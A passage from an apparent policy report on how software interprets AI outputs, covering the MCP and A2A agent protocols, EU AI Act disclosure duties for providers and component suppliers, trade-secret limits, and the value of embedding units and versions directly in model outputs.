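Compliance with the architecture is now a condition of purchase. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* names six software suppliers, all of which must remain compliant. The Air Force plans to choose a primary supplier by summer 2027.

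### Agent protocols

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect language models to tools and data. Google followed in 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to one another. Both companies have since handed their protocols to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects.

An MCP tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for its inputs, and since June 2025 it can also have a schema for its outputs. An A2A agent publishes a "card" that lists its skills and the formats it accepts and returns. Suppose a tool estimates repair times and its output schema requires a number. The receiving model can tell whether 3 means minutes or hours only if the description states the unit, and it must still read the description correctly and apply it.

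Both projects have published conformance tests, which check whether messages follow the protocol. These tests can't detect wrong content in a valid message, and inaccurate values were the most common serious fault in the tool calls that *Agent Seer* examined. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends faithfully reproducing a system's tool outputs and protocols, such as MCP, in the test environment. It also recommends checking the resulting state, such as whether an agent updated a file correctly. This check could reveal a misreading that a protocol test would miss.

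The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry standards, open protocols and research on agent security. These protocols remain voluntary.

### The EU AI Act

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to make high-risk AI systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses it professionally. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

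| Provision | Who supplies the information | Who receives it | What bears on reading the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer | Accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, how to interpret the output |
| Article 25(4) | Supplier of a component | Provider of the high-risk system | Information and technical access the provider needs to comply, under a written agreement |
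| Annex IV | Provider of a high-risk system | Authorities and official assessors | How the system interacts with other software, including other AI systems |
| Article 53 and Annex XII | Provider of a general-purpose model | Firms that build the model into AI systems | Capabilities and limitations, and the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs |

Article 53 has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce it since August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The other three provisions do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already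 covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The Act exempts some open-source work. Article 25(4) doesn't cover free and open-source components, unless they are general-purpose models. Article 53's documentation duties don't cover open-source general-purpose models either, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

The Act gives rights and duties to people and organisations, not to the programs that read an output. What such a program's developer learns about the AI component can depend on how the customer buys the software. Suppose a hospital buys a high-risk pneumonia detector from one firm and an ordinary program that sorts X-rays by the detector's scores from another. The detector's provider must give instructions to the hospital, as the deployer, but Article 13 doesn't entitle the sorting program's developer to them, so the developer relies on the hospital to pass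 them on. If one firm instead buys in the detector and sells both parts as a single high-risk system, that firm is the provider, and Article 25(4) requires the detector's supplier to agree with it in writing on what information to share.

Annex IV addresses interaction between machines most directly, but it governs technical documentation for authorities, and developers of other programs have no general right to see that documentation. Annex XII applies to information for developers, but its minimum list covers the format of outputs in more detail than their meaning. The list doesn't mention units or what a confidence score represents, though the general duty to explain a model's limitations could cover some of this.

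Article 15 of the EU AI Act offers an indirect safeguard by requiring high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people or other systems. A provider could hardly show this resilience without testing how the parts work together. But the Act doesn't require the output itself to carry its unit, version or definition. A provider can put these in instructions written for people, which a programmer then has to turn into code.

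### Secrecy and unread documents

Suppliers have reasons to limit what they disclose. Competitors could learn from details of the training data, and a list of the payments a fraud model misses would help fraudsters. The Act makes the information duties in Article 53 subject to trade secret protection, and its recitals describe similar protection for component suppliers.

This argument is much stronger for training data and weights than for most of what a receiving program needs. A supplier reveals little by stating that a duration is in minutes or that a score is not a probability, and customers could often work this out from the outputs anyway. Known failures are the hardest case, but a supplier could share them with a buyer under a confidentiality agreement.

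Some of the information doesn't exist until the buyer collects it. The maker of a mammography system can't say how its scores will behave on a device that was rare in its test data, but it can list which devices it tested the system on, so that the hospital knows when to run its own check.

Disclosure also helps only if someone uses it. Google explained how to read its sentiment scores, yet 39% of the audited programs that used the scores did not follow its advice. Documents can go out of date too. Cummaudo and colleagues found that hosted image services changed their labels within 11 months, and IHE warns that medical codes also change, so receiving programs may have to support old and new codes at the same time.

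A supplier can reduce both problems by putting the information in the output, as Sculley and colleagues recommend:

`{"duration": 3, "unit": "hours", "model": "repair-2.1"}`

The garage's program can then convert the hours, and stop if it finds a unit or version it does not recognize. This produces a visible error instead of an unnoticed misreading, but only if the developer writes the check and the model fills in the unit correctly.
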